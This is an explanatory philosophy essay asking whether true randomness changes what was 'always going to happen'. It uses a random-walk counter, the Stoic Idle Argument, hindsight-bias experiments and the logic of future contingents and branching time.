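# Does true randomness change what was always going to happen?

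## Deterministic and random models

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Timothy O'Connor and Christopher Franklin's *Free Will* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an ancient debate among the Hellenistic schools over what this means for human freedom. The Stoics held that prior causes settle every human choice but that our choices are still up to us. Epicurus rejected determinism and held that the atoms that make up everything, including souls, occasionally swerve slightly from their usual paths. Readers have often taken the swerve as an attempt to make room for free choice, though nobody knows how Epicurus thought it would do that.

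Pierre-Simon Laplace gave determinism its best-known modern expression in 1814. He imagined an intelligence that knows every force and every position at one instant and calculates the whole future and past from them. Many people later concluded from twentieth-century physics that some events happen by pure chance. The effect of such chance is less obvious than it seems, so this section starts with models small enough to check by hand.

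### States, laws and histories

A *state* is a complete description of a system at one moment, in as much detail as the laws require. A *law* links each state to what may follow it. A *history* is one complete course of events that the laws allow.

In a deterministic model, the law is a function that gives exactly one state for each starting state *i* and time *t*. The philosopher of physics Jacob Barandes writes this function as *f*(*i*, *t*) in *The Stochastic-Quantum Theorem* (2023). For a given starting state, its values over time are the system's history. In a random (or stochastic) model, the law instead consists of transition probabilities, one for each pair of starting and later states. Each is the probability that a system that began in the first state will be in the second at time *t*. For any one starting state and time, these probabilities add up to 1.

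Take a counter that starts at 0 and moves one step, up or down, at each tick of a clock. Under the deterministic rule its steps alternate, +1 and then −1, so it reads 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. (It may seem that the counter has to store its last step, in which case the reading alone would fall short of a full state. But one can put the same rule as "from an even number go up, from an odd number go down", and then the reading is all the law needs.)

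Under the random rule a fair coin decides each step. After one tick the counter stands at +1 or −1, with probability 1/2 each. After two it stands at +2 with probability 1/4, at 0 with probability 1/2, and at −2 with probability 1/4. Three ticks make eight possible histories, each with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and several of them end in the same place:

| Reading after three ticks | Steps that lead there | Probability, random rule | Probability, alternating rule |
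|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | up up up | 1/8 | 0 |
| +1 | up up down; up down up; down up up | 3/8 | 1 |
| −1 | down down up; down up down; up down down | 3/8 | 0 |
| −3 | down down down | 1/8 | 0 |

The last column writes the alternating rule in the same format as the coin rule. A deterministic model is the special case of a random one in which every transition probability is 0 or 1. Since the probabilities from a given state must add up to 1, exactly one of them is 1. So each state has exactly one successor, and we recover the function *f*. Barandes (2025), in *Quantum Systems as Indivisible Stochastic Processes*, treats a system that obeys Newton's equations of motion as a stochastic process whose probabilities are all 1 or 0. Describing the system this way doesn't make it random. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*,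 makes the same construction and remarks that the result is "still 'really' a deterministic system".

The test applies to individual steps, not to whole infinite histories. If the coin is tossed forever, each possible history has probability 0, because 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × … approaches 0, yet one of those histories still happens.

A random model still has laws. Under the coin rule, the counter cannot jump from 0 to 7, and the probability of 1/2 is as much a part of the rule as the size of the step. Barandes separates these transition probabilities, which stay the same on every run of the model, from the probabilities of the starting states, which may differ from run to run. Uncertainty about the starting state does not make a model random. If nobody knows whether the alternating counter started at 0 or at 2, nobody can say where it will be after three ticks, but the model is still deterministic.

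Not all non-deterministic models are random. John Norton, a philosopher of physics, described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a certain shape. Newton's equations allow the ball to stay there for ever or to start sliding at any moment in any direction, and they give no probabilities for when it starts. Antony Eagle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, counts this as indeterminism without chance, though other philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. The coin counter's rule, by contrast, gives a definite probability for each thing that may happen next.

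### What a replay gives

A *replay* is an imagined rerun from exactly the same earlier state under exactly the same laws. Nothing else carries over from the first run, so the replay includes no record of how the coin fell.

The alternating counter reads 0, 1, 0, 1 every time it is replayed from 0. When the coin counter is replayed, its three ticks can come out in any of eight ways, so the replay matches the original run with probability 1/8. For a run of twenty ticks, the probability is 1 in 1,048,576.

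A replay of a random process can repeat the original, so a single match doesn't show whether the process is random. A single mismatch would prove that more than one future was possible, provided the replay started from the same state and followed the same laws.

The chance of an outcome also depends on when the replay starts. Suppose the coin counter has gone up twice and stands at +2. A replay from that moment will end one tick later at +3 or +1 with equal probability, and it cannot end at −3. The chance of +3 was 1/8 at the beginning, is 1/2 after two steps up, and is 1 or 0 after the third toss.

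Two counters can both read 0, 1, 0, 1 while following different rules. One follows the alternating rule. The other follows the coin rule, and the coin happens to fall up, down, up. Their histories are identical, so inspecting them can't reveal which rule each counter followed. The counters differ only in what else could have happened. Whether an outcome is a matter of chance depends on the process behind it. In Eagle's example, a coin that shows heads does so by chance if somebody tossed it, but not if somebody set it down that way up.

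### Things that only look random

*True randomness* is chance that would remain even if somebody knew every fact about the earlier state. Much of what people call random is not random in this sense.

Some apparent randomness is ignorance. If a coin has landed and is hidden under a cup, the fair odds on heads are 1/2 only because the guesser doesn't know how it landed. Even the toss may have been less random than it seemed. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, mentions experiments in which coins flipped under precisely controlled conditions behaved identically every time. The coin in the counter example therefore has to be idealised. A better example would be a radioactive atom watched for one half-life, the period in which it has an even chance of decaying. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, the fullest possible description of the atom leaves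 open when it will decay, but that reading has serious rivals, some of them deterministic.

*Chaos* is a property of certain deterministic systems: tiny differences in the starting state grow until the later histories are unrelated. Hoefer's example is an ideal billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. Each bounce off the obstacle widens the gap between two almost identical shots. A list of which quarter of the table the ball is in, recorded every thirty seconds, will look random, but a record of its position to within two centimetres, taken ten times a second, will not. The ball follows Newton's laws throughout, and a replay from *exactly* the same position and direction would give exactly the same path, but chaos prevents anyone from predicting that path from slightly inaccurate measurements.

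A *pseudo-random generator* is a deterministic procedure that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long string of numbers with no visible pattern. The US standards agency NIST defines pseudorandom data as the output of a process that is deterministic but effectively random to anyone who can't see its inner workings. Python comes with such a generator, the Mersenne Twister, which runs through 2^19937 − 1 steps before it repeats, a number about six thousand digits long. The Python documentation calls it "completely deterministic". A counter that took its steps from this generator would wander much like the coin counter, but it would follow the same path again if it were restarted from the same seed.

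If the coin under the cup, the billiard ball or the Mersenne Twister started again from the same complete state, it would do the same thing again, while a truly random process might not. Nobody can carry out a perfect replay of anything, and ordinary observation is a poor substitute because a record that looks random is weak evidence of true randomness. Werndl proves that for many deterministic systems there is a random process that yields the same predictions, as long as the observer's instruments can't tell some distinct states apart, which is true of real instruments.

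### Determinism as a claim about the world

So far, determinism has meant a property of models. As a thesis about the world, it needs a more careful definition, and Hoefer's is the most useful here. Under that definition, determinism is true if and only if, given how things are at some time, "the way things go thereafter is fixed as a matter of natural law".

"How things are" has to cover the whole world. If someone looks up tonight, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer, the state of the solar system a month ago did not fix that, because the starlight had not yet entered the solar system. "Fixed" here means logically entailed. A complete description of the world at one time, together with a complete statement of the laws, entails every later truth about what happens. Some philosophers, including Eagle, use a stronger definition, on which any two histories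 under the same laws that agree completely at one moment agree at every other moment.

Determinism doesn't require that anyone could do the calculation, so Laplace's intelligence illustrates determinism but isn't part of its definition. Determinism also differs from the claim that every event has a cause. Kadri Vihvelin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), warns that almost all older writers on free will treated the two as the same. A cause may make its effect likely without making it certain. For example, a dose of radiation can cause a patient's tumour even though the same dose might have done that patient no harm. So every event could have a cause even if determinism is false.

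Because determinism is a claim about everything, one truly random event is enough to make it false. Suppose the counter follows the alternating rule at every tick except the 500th, when a toss of the coin determines its move. Just before the toss, it stands at 1. If it moves down to 0, it will alternate between 0 and 1 forever; if it moves up to 2, it will alternate between 2 and 3. Every other step still follows from the one before, but the starting state and the laws no longer entail where the counter will stand at tick 501 or at tick one million.

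Hoefer imagines a world, which he admits is unrealistic, where particles pop into existence spontaneously, but only once in a thousand years within a region a thousand light years in radius. Determinism would be strictly false there, but anyone who had worried about free action under determinism would have just as much reason to worry. This seems right, and it is a reason to distrust quick arguments from "determinism is false" to "we are free". The falsity of determinism means only that at some point the earlier state and the laws leave more than one future open. It doesn't follow that any such point lies near a human decision, or even that chance settles which future occurs.

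### Free will

Philosophers use "free will" to mean, in O'Connor and Franklin's words, "a significant kind of control over one's actions". They disagree about what this control requires. Some say that a person acts freely only if able to do otherwise, others say that the person must be the real source of the action, and many accept both conditions. On a very strict reading of "able to do otherwise", the other action must have been possible with everything up to the moment of decision held the same. A replay of the decision could then come out differently, which determinism rules out. Some philosophers accept this reading, while others think it is the wrong test of an ability.

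*Compatibilism* is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist need not believe that determinism is true. *Incompatibilism* is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. *Libertarianism*, which is unrelated to the political view, is the view that incompatibilism is true and people have free will, so a libertarian must hold that determinism is false. A hard determinist is an incompatibilist who thinks determinism is true and that people therefore lack free will. Vihvelin uses the term "impossibilists" for philosophers who think free will is impossible for creatures like us whether or not determinism is true.

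Libertarians about free will need indeterminism of the right kind and in the right place. If a single particle a thousand light years away moved at random, determinism would be false, but that would not support their view.

Suppose the coin counter's three tosses were truly random and it now stands at +1. Was it always going to stand at +1? And if some of the steps that lead to a human decision are random in the same way, does that give libertarian free will any support that it would lack under determinism?

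## Four meanings of "it was always going to happen"

Whether the coin counter was always going to stand at +1 depends on what "always going to" means, and people use the phrase to make at least four different claims. Suppose that a woman recovers from pneumonia and a friend remarks that she was always going to. The friend may mean that her recovery was

- *determined in advance*: an earlier state of the world, together with the laws, necessitated it;
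- *true in advance*: "she will recover" was already true, whether or not anything necessitated it;
- *knowable in advance*: someone with enough information and computing power could have predicted it with certainty;
- *unavoidable whatever one does*: it was bound to happen however she, her doctor and everyone else chose to act.

Truth in advance is the weakest of these claims. If an earlier state necessitated the recovery, or if it was bound to happen whatever anyone did, then it was true beforehand that she would recover. The same goes for knowledge, since nobody can know what isn't true. But truth in advance can hold without the rest. Cicero, in *De Fato* (44 BC, translated by Rackham in 1942), reports an example from the Greek sceptic Carneades. It had been true from all eternity that Marcellus, three times consul of Rome, would die at sea, but no causes already at work in the world made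 it so. Carneades held that not even Apollo, the god of prophecy, could foretell such a thing. Nor was the death unavoidable, since a man who stays on land does not die at sea. (Some philosophers deny that there are any truths about what is still open. If they are right, Marcellus's death was not even true in advance.)

An event can be determined without being unavoidable, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose determinism is true and the woman recovered because she telephoned a doctor, who prescribed an antibiotic. The state of the world a century earlier then necessitated her recovery, but only by necessitating the call, the prescription and the drug's effect on the bacteria. Without the call she would have died, so her recovery depended on what she did even though it was determined. The reverse can happen with fate, which Hoefer's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces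 to the will of the gods, their foreknowledge or some purpose built into the universe. A god who wants a ship to sink, and who would counter every attempt to save it, makes the sinking unavoidable for the crew even if earlier states and the laws of nature did not determine it.

Being knowable in advance is closer to being determined. If an earlier state leaves an event open, nobody could predict that event with certainty from that state. But an earlier state may settle events that no predictor in the world could work out. And predicting an event doesn't make it unavoidable. A perfect predictor would have foreseen the woman's recovery by foreseeing her telephone call.

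True randomness affects the four claims differently:

| Claim | What true randomness does to it | The coin counter's +1 after three ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Determined in advance | Defeats it for any fact that differs between the histories still possible, and for no others | Open until the third toss |
| True in advance | Nothing by itself; philosophers disagree about whether open outcomes have truths beforehand | Disputed |
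| Knowable in advance | Rules out certainty about whatever is open, but often allows near-certainty | Probability 3/8 at the start and 1/2 after two ticks |
| Unavoidable whatever one does | Nothing by itself; it matters whether the outcome depends on what people do | Not bound to happen, though nobody could steer the coin |

### What chance leaves open, and for how long

Even in a random model, some things can be determined in advance. Each tick of the coin counter changes the reading by exactly 1, so the reading switches between even and odd every time. After three ticks, it is odd and no more than 3 away from zero in all eight histories. Both facts were determined from the start. The coin flips determine only which of the four odd numbers in that range the counter shows.

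Some facts about long runs are also extremely likely without being determined. Because ups and downs mostly cancel, the typical distance from zero grows only as the square root of the number of ticks. After 10,000 ticks the standard deviation of the reading is 100, and the counter lies within 200 of zero with probability about 95%. But the coin could fall up 10,000 times in a row, although the probability of that begins with 3,010 zeros after the decimal point. So the starting state and the rule guarantee that the reading is even, but not that it is within 200 of zero.

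Different facts about the same reading can become fixed at different times. Suppose the coin falls up, up, down, and the counter ends at +1. Before the first toss, it was already fixed that the final reading would be odd. After the second, it was also fixed that the reading would be above zero, because one more step from +2 can't take the counter below +1. Only the third toss fixed the reading at exactly +1. The question "When did it become inevitable?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies which fact "it" refers to.

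If chance acts only once, everything afterwards may be as fixed as in a deterministic model. Take again the counter that alternates at every tick except the 500th, when a coin decides. The toss settles whether the counter will read 0 or 2 at tick one million. A visitor who arrived at tick 501 and worked out the rule could correctly say that this reading was already fixed, but not that it always had been. Similarly, if a random radioactive decay damages a cell, and everything after that leads deterministically to a tumour, then the tumour was going to happen from the day of the decay, but not from the patient's birth.

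Hoefer imagines particles that appear spontaneously, one per thousand years in each region a thousand light years in radius. They would have this effect on a whole world. If they appear at an even rate and nothing travels faster than light, a particle can affect someone's life only if it appears near enough for its influence to arrive before the person dies. The chance of even one such particle appearing during an eighty-year life is about 1 in 100,000, so in nearly every case the state of the world at birth would fix the entire life.

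Over the 10,000 years before the death, however, about 2,500 particles would have appeared early enough and near enough to have some influence. Most might make no noticeable difference, but small differences grow in chaotic systems, so one of them could have changed who was born. The particles therefore limit how far back the death was fixed, while changing almost nothing in a person's experience.

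### What a predictor could know

Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to his imagined intelligence, now called Laplace's demon. In a deterministic world, this demon, which predicts without disturbing anything, could know exactly the things that are determined. That may be why people so often treat determinism and predictability as the same thing. Hoefer notes that even the philosopher of science Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability.

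True randomness prevents the demon from predicting the outcome with certainty. At the start of the coin counter's run, the demon knows everything about the state, but however intelligent it is, it can only give +1 a probability of 3/8.

Real predictors are in a worse position than the demon even if determinism is true. According to Hoefer, mathematical work in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries showed that no intelligence inside a world remotely like ours, even an infinite one, could have enough computing power to predict that world's future. Another obstacle has nothing to do with computing power. If a lamp is wired to come on when a computer announces "off" and stay off when it announces "on", the computer can't announce a correct prediction about the lamp. The whole arrangement can still be deterministic, and an observer who kept quiet could work out what the computer and the lamp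 would do.

Chaos makes prediction even harder. Suppose the error in a forecast of the billiard ball's path doubles each time the ball hits the obstacle in the middle of the table. Since 2^10 is 1,024, measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about ten hits. Another thousandfold improvement adds about ten more. The ball's path is determined for as long as it rolls, but anyone using real instruments can know it only a short way ahead.

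Random systems, by contrast, can be highly predictable in bulk. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay. But in a sample of a trillion atoms, the number that decay in one half-life will be within a million of 500 billion, a margin of 0.0002 per cent, with probability about 95%. A forecast that accurate would be remarkable for a chaotic billiard ball after a minute. The philosopher Patrick Suppes suggests in *Indeterminism or Instability, Does It Matter?* that the right contrast may be between stable and unstable phenomena instead of between deterministic and indeterministic ones. For questions about prediction, this is surely right, because a stable random system can be easier to predict than an unstable deterministic one.

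This seems less right for questions about freedom. Hoefer compares the demon to someone who watches a marionette and can see the strings. People are alarmed by the strings themselves, whether or not a demon exists or looks at them.

### The Idle Argument

In everyday speech, "fatalism" means an attitude of resignation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, philosophers usually use the word for the view that nobody ever has the power to act differently from how they do. The claim that an event is unavoidable whatever one does differs from both. Even if the woman with pneumonia had no power to refrain from calling the doctor, her recovery might still have depended on the call.

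An ancient argument tries to show that nothing ever depends on such calls. Cicero gives it in roughly this form:

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Greeks called this argument the *argos logos*, or idle argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing. Critics used it against the Stoics, who held that everything happens by fate.

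Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus (apud Eus., Praep. Ev. VI 8) a Source*, points out that "whether or not" means something different in each of the first two premises. In the first, it means that you will recover *even if you don't call a doctor*, so the call isn't necessary. In the second, it means that you will not recover *even if you do*, so the call isn't enough. The conclusion is that you are not in the one situation where calling would make a difference, in which you would recover with a doctor but not without one.

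Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied that some outcomes are "co-fated" with the actions that lead to them. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. Likewise, the patient may be fated to call the doctor and to recover as a result. In another ancient report, which Ferreira takes to answer a related objection about praise and blame, Chrysippus gives the example of a boxer called Hegesarchus, who someone predicts will leave the ring without taking a punch. It would be absurd to conclude that Hegesarchus can fight with his arms down, because the prediction was based on how well he guards himself.

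Chrysippus's reply does locate the mistake, which is in the first premise. "You will recover" only describes the history that actually unfolds, so it doesn't follow that you would also have recovered in a history where you stayed in bed and called nobody.

Chrysippus did allow that some outcomes are "simple". Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does. In Ferreira's account, the historian of philosophy David Sedley takes this to mean that Socrates might have escaped from prison and been caught again, or fallen ill while fleeing, but would have died on that same day in every case. Susanne Bobzien, another scholar of the Stoics, objects that this gives people an excuse for laziness again, since any patient could suppose that his own death was of this kind. Whatever Chrysippus meant, Sedley's reading illustrates real unavoidability well, because an unavoidable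 outcome would have to follow from every course of action a person could choose.

The philosopher Tad Brennan thinks Chrysippus's reply fails. According to *Brennan Chapter 16*, a set of university course notes by Bailly, Brennan objects that the reply works only if people know that a particular action is necessary for the result they want, which they almost never do. He adds that co-fated events are just more links in the same chain. Passengers in a rocket falling into the sun gain nothing from learning that they are co-fated to cross the orbit of Venus first. Neither point seems decisive. A patient doesn't need to know that a doctor is necessary, only that calling one improves the odds. And the passengers' situation is hopeless because nothing they do affects where the rocket goes, whereas most people with pneumonia can do something that affects whether they recover.

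Bailly tries adding chance, first as uncaused events that may cure or kill the patient and then as probabilities, and concludes that both lead back to where the argument started. The Idle Argument does not depend on determinism. Cicero observes that one can drop the word "fated" and say instead that "you will recover" has been true from all eternity, and the rest of the argument still follows. A textbook chapter, *Fatalism*, makes a similar point about a related argument from truths about the future. That argument applies equally to the moment when a uranium atom decays, which physics leaves undetermined.

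Chrysippus's reply also holds if some events are truly random. Suppose 75 per cent of patients recover if they call a doctor and 25 per cent if they don't. Calling raises the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so it is equally worthwhile whether hidden differences between patients determine who recovers or each recovery is truly random. If 75 per cent recover with or without a doctor, calling is pointless in both cases. The value of calling depends on whether it changes the chance of recovery, not on how many futures the earlier state leaves open.

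### Why the past looks inevitable

People who look back on an event often feel that it had to happen. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tried to measure how much of this feeling comes from knowing the outcome. He called it "creeping determinism" to distinguish it from the philosophical belief that whatever happens has to happen.

In the first experiment, students in Israel read descriptions, about 150 words long, of little-known events. One was the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the description. Others read an extra sentence that gave one of four possible outcomes as the real one, and for three of these four groups the sentence was false. All of them then estimated how probable each outcome had been, in the light of the description. These are the averages for the English-speaking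 students, with 20 in each group:

| Outcome | Students who did not know the ending | Students who read that the war ended this way |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. In every one, students judged the reported outcome more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading an outcome also changed which facts seemed important to them. Students who read that the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than students who read that the Gurkhas had won.

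In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and then tried to answer as if they didn't know it. The average gap was still 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome overestimated the others' foresight by 8.7 points. The students could not set aside what they had learned, or did not realise that it had influenced them.

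Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication record kept by the reproducible-research network FORRT, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a replication titled *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference in their planned test, but a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The third replication, by Pinto (2024), also failed, but its summary is so similar to that of Seda and colleagues that it may describe the same Brazilian sample.

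The wider literature supports a real but modest hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size. They also found that effects were larger for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, the kind of material Fischhoff used.

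Hardly any of Fischhoff's students concluded that the outcome had been inevitable. Only 2.1 per cent of those who read an outcome gave it a probability of 100 per cent, and the rest merely thought it likelier than they otherwise would have. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, separate the belief that an event had to happen from the belief that one knew it would, much as determination differs from knowability. They describe the evidence as sparse, but cite experiments in which a good story about causes mainly strengthens "it had to happen", while the wish to feel competent or in control mainly strengthens "I knew it would". They also report the psychologist Robyn Dawes's explanation that people can see, looking forward, that many causes may lead to many outcomes, but in hindsight they search for what led to the one outcome that occurred and neglect the part that randomness played.

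This is a reason not to treat the feeling of inevitability as evidence for determinism, though it isn't evidence against determinism either. Even without any bias, we can learn very little from a single outcome about whether it had to happen. Fischhoff gives the example of a nuclear war in the 1960s. The fact that there was none refutes only someone who put the probability at 100 per cent, not someone who put it at 7 or 98.6 per cent.

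Suppose the coin counter stands at +1 after three ticks, and somebody then proposes that it was bound to. This hypothesis gives +1 a probability of 1, while the coin rule gives it 3/8, but the resulting 8 to 3 advantage is unfair because the proposer chose the hypothesis after seeing the reading. Had the counter stood at −3, the proposal would have been that it was bound to reach −3. The fair rival to the coin rule is that the counter was bound to reach *some* particular reading, which nobody knew before the run. If we assign the four possible readings the same probabilities as the coin rule does, this rival also gives +1 a probability of 3/8, and the observation favours neither hypothesis. If we assign each reading a probability of 1/4, the observation favours the coin rule by 3 to 2.

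Repetition is much more informative. Under the coin rule, the probability that nine further runs from the same state would all end at +1 is about 1 in 6,800, whereas under a deterministic rule they would be certain to. Historians can't run this test, because nobody can restart the war of 1814 from the same state.

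## Whether a random outcome was already true beforehand

Suppose a truly random coin lands heads on Wednesday. No earlier state of the world guaranteed this, and on Tuesday even Laplace's demon could only have given heads a probability of 1/2. Was it already *true* on Tuesday that the coin would land heads? Of the four meanings of "it was always going to happen", only truth in advance is still disputed for such a coin.

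Aristotle raised the question in the fourth century BC, in the ninth chapter of *On Interpretation*. Suppose one person says today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow and another says that there won't. Must one of them already be right? Aristotle considered an argument that if so, everything happens by necessity. If something is white now, it was true to say earlier that it would be white, and likewise it was always true to say that whatever has happened would happen. But if that was always true, the event could not have failed to happen. Aristotle rejected this conclusion, which would make deliberation pointless. He held that there must either be a battle tomorrow or not be one, but that neither outcome is necessary. Scholars still disagree about which step of the argument he gave up.

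Logicians call a statement about something still open, such as "there will be a sea battle tomorrow", a *future contingent*.

### From past truth to necessity

A generation after Aristotle, Diodorus Cronus argued that three claims cannot all be true: that every truth about the past is necessary, that nothing impossible follows from something possible, and that some things are possible that neither are nor will be true. He rejected the third claim and defined the possible as what either is or will be true. On his view, if the coin lands heads on Wednesday, tails on Wednesday was never possible.

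Nobody knows exactly how Diodorus reached his conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, his reasoning was probably close to an argument that the medieval logician Richard Lavenham set out in about 1380. Lavenham was writing about God's foreknowledge, but the argument works without God. On Tuesday, with the coin in place of Lavenham's event, it goes like this:

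1. Either the coin will land heads tomorrow or it will not.
2. Every truth about the past is now necessary.
3. If the coin will land heads tomorrow, then yesterday it was going to land heads two days later.
4. So if the coin will land heads tomorrow, it is now necessary that yesterday it was going to land heads two days later. (From 2 and 3.)
5. If it is now necessary that yesterday it was going to land heads two days later, then it is now necessary that it will land heads tomorrow.
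6. So if the coin will land heads tomorrow, it will necessarily land heads. (From 4 and 5.)
7. By the same reasoning, if it will not land heads, it necessarily will not.
8. So whatever the coin does tomorrow, it will do necessarily. (From 1, 6 and 7.)

An outcome is "necessary" here if nothing can now prevent it. The outcome of the Second World War is necessary in this sense today, though it wasn't in 1940. The argument has no premises about causes or laws of nature. If it is sound, no coin or atom has ever had more than one outcome open to it.

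The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior put the argument into symbols in the 1950s and 1960s. He wrote *F*(1) for "one day from now it will be the case that", *P*(1) for "one day ago it was the case that", and □ for "it is now necessary that". Let H stand for "the coin lands heads". Then *P*(1)*F*(1)*F*(1)H, read from left to right, means that one day ago it was the case that a day later it would be the case that a day after that the coin lands heads. The argument uses five principles:

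| Principle | In symbols | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen was going to happen | *F*(1)H → *P*(1)*F*(1)*F*(1)H | Peirceans |
| A day back and a day forward leads to now | □(*P*(1)*F*(1)q → q) | None of the schools below |
| The past is necessary | *P*(1)q → □*P*(1)q | Ockhamists, supervaluationists, relativists |
| What follows necessarily from something necessary is necessary | (□(q → r) ∧ □q) → □r | None of the schools below |
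| Future excluded middle | *F*(1)H ∨ *F*(1)¬H | Peirceans, Łukasiewicz |

Suppose *F*(1)H is true. Since what will happen was going to happen, *P*(1)*F*(1)*F*(1)H is also true. That is a statement about the past, so by the necessity of the past we can put □ in front of it. *P*(1)*F*(1) moves one day back and then one day forward, so we can drop it, which leaves □*F*(1)H. The same steps lead from *F*(1)¬H to □*F*(1)¬H, and by future excluded middle, either *F*(1)H or *F*(1)¬H is true.

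Lavenham thought that the past is not always necessary, as William of Ockham had argued earlier in the fourteenth century. Ockham had also noticed that "if A, then necessarily B" is ambiguous. Malpass and Wawer (2012), in *A future for the thin red line*, explain that it can mean that the whole conditional is necessary, or that B is necessary once A is true. It is trivially necessary that if the coin will land heads, it will land heads, but it doesn't follow that heads is necessary. This distinction alone doesn't defeat Lavenham's argument, which uses the past to argue that the outcome is necessary, so an Ockhamist has to explain why some truths about the past are still open.

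The explanation is that some statements are about the past only in their grammar. Malpass and Wawer's example is "That was my last cigarette", which is true only if the speaker never smokes again. The truth of "Yesterday it was going to land heads two days later" likewise depends on what the coin does on Wednesday. Philosophers call such truths *soft facts* and contrast them with *hard facts*, such as the coin's position on Monday. *Retro-Closure Principle and Omniscience* (De Florio and Frigerio, 2023) gives an ordinary example of a soft fact. In 1939 the First World War acquired the property of having ended 21 years before the Second broke out, and nothing that happened in 1918 had to change. Critics reply that if "it will land heads" was true on Monday, something on Monday must have made it true, and that would be a hard fact. But this assumes that whatever makes a statement true has to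 exist when the statement does, whereas "It rained here last week" is true because of last week's rain.

### Branching time

In September 1958 Saul Kripke, then 17, wrote to Prior that in an indeterministic system time should perhaps take the form of a tree instead of a line. Each moment has several possible next moments, and each of those has several more. The coin counter's tree has one moment before the first toss, two after it, four after the second and eight after the third. (Three of the eight have the same reading, +1, but are different moments because their pasts differ.) The tree forks only towards the future, so every moment has many possible futures but only one past. A complete path through the tree is called a history.

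In the system that Prior called Ockhamist, a statement is true or false at a moment *on a history*. On Tuesday, *F*(1)H is true on the histories where the coin lands heads a day later and false on the others. The symbol □ means "on every history through this moment". The necessity of the past then fails just where Ockham wanted it to. On a history with heads, it is true on Tuesday that on Monday the coin was going to land heads, but this isn't true on every history through Tuesday.

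But someone who says on Tuesday that the coin will land heads doesn't specify which history the prediction should be judged against. One suggestion is to use the history the speaker has in mind. Malpass and Wawer reply with an example set in a betting shop. Samantha says that a horse called Knobbly Knees will win, and has in mind a future in which it does. Jonny says it won't, and has in mind a future in which it loses. By this rule both predictions are true, and Samantha's remains true even when the horse comes last, although no bookmaker would pay her.

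There are four better-known answers.

Defenders of a *thin red line* hold that one history is actual, even though the laws allow others. "It will land heads" is true on Tuesday if the coin lands heads in that history. This view is closer to Ockham's own than Prior's "Ockhamist" system is, because Ockham thought God knows which future is the actual one.

On the *Peircean* view, named after the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, "it will land heads" means that the coin lands heads in every future still possible. Before a random toss, both "it will land heads" and "it will land tails" are therefore false. Prior preferred this view because he believed in free choice. He wrote that anything a free agent does "wasn't going to be the case until that agent decided that it was". The philosopher Patrick Todd defends a modern version, on which all future contingents, such as these two claims about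 the coin, are false.

In 1970, Richmond Thomason proposed *supervaluationism*, which keeps Prior's simpler meaning of "will" and brings in the other histories only afterwards. A statement is true at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither true nor false.

MacFarlane (2003), in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, proposes *relativism*, the view that a prediction's truth also depends on when someone assesses it. On Wednesday, once the coin has landed heads, the only histories that count are those that include both Tuesday's prediction and Wednesday's result, and the prediction is true in all of them.

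Here are the verdicts on the coin, assuming that it does land heads and, for the first row, that the red line runs that way:

| View | Tuesday: "It will land heads tomorrow" | Tuesday: "It will land heads or it will land tails" | Wednesday, after heads: was Tuesday's prediction true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin red line | True, though nobody can know it | True | Yes |
| Peircean, Todd | False | False | No, it was false |
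| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | True | "It was going to land heads" is now true, but on Tuesday the prediction did not hold on every open history |
| Relativism | Neither, as assessed on Tuesday | True | Yes, as assessed on Wednesday |

None of these views implies that heads was necessary on Tuesday. They differ over what a speaker commits to by using the word "will", and each has a drawback.

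Supervaluationists must accept that "heads or tails" can be true when neither half is. That is odd, but a simpler system has a worse problem. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave future contingents a third truth value, "undetermined", and worked out the value of an "or" statement from the values of its parts. In his system, "it will land heads or it will not" is undetermined, just like "it will land heads or it will land heads". Prior objected that the first statement is plainly true.

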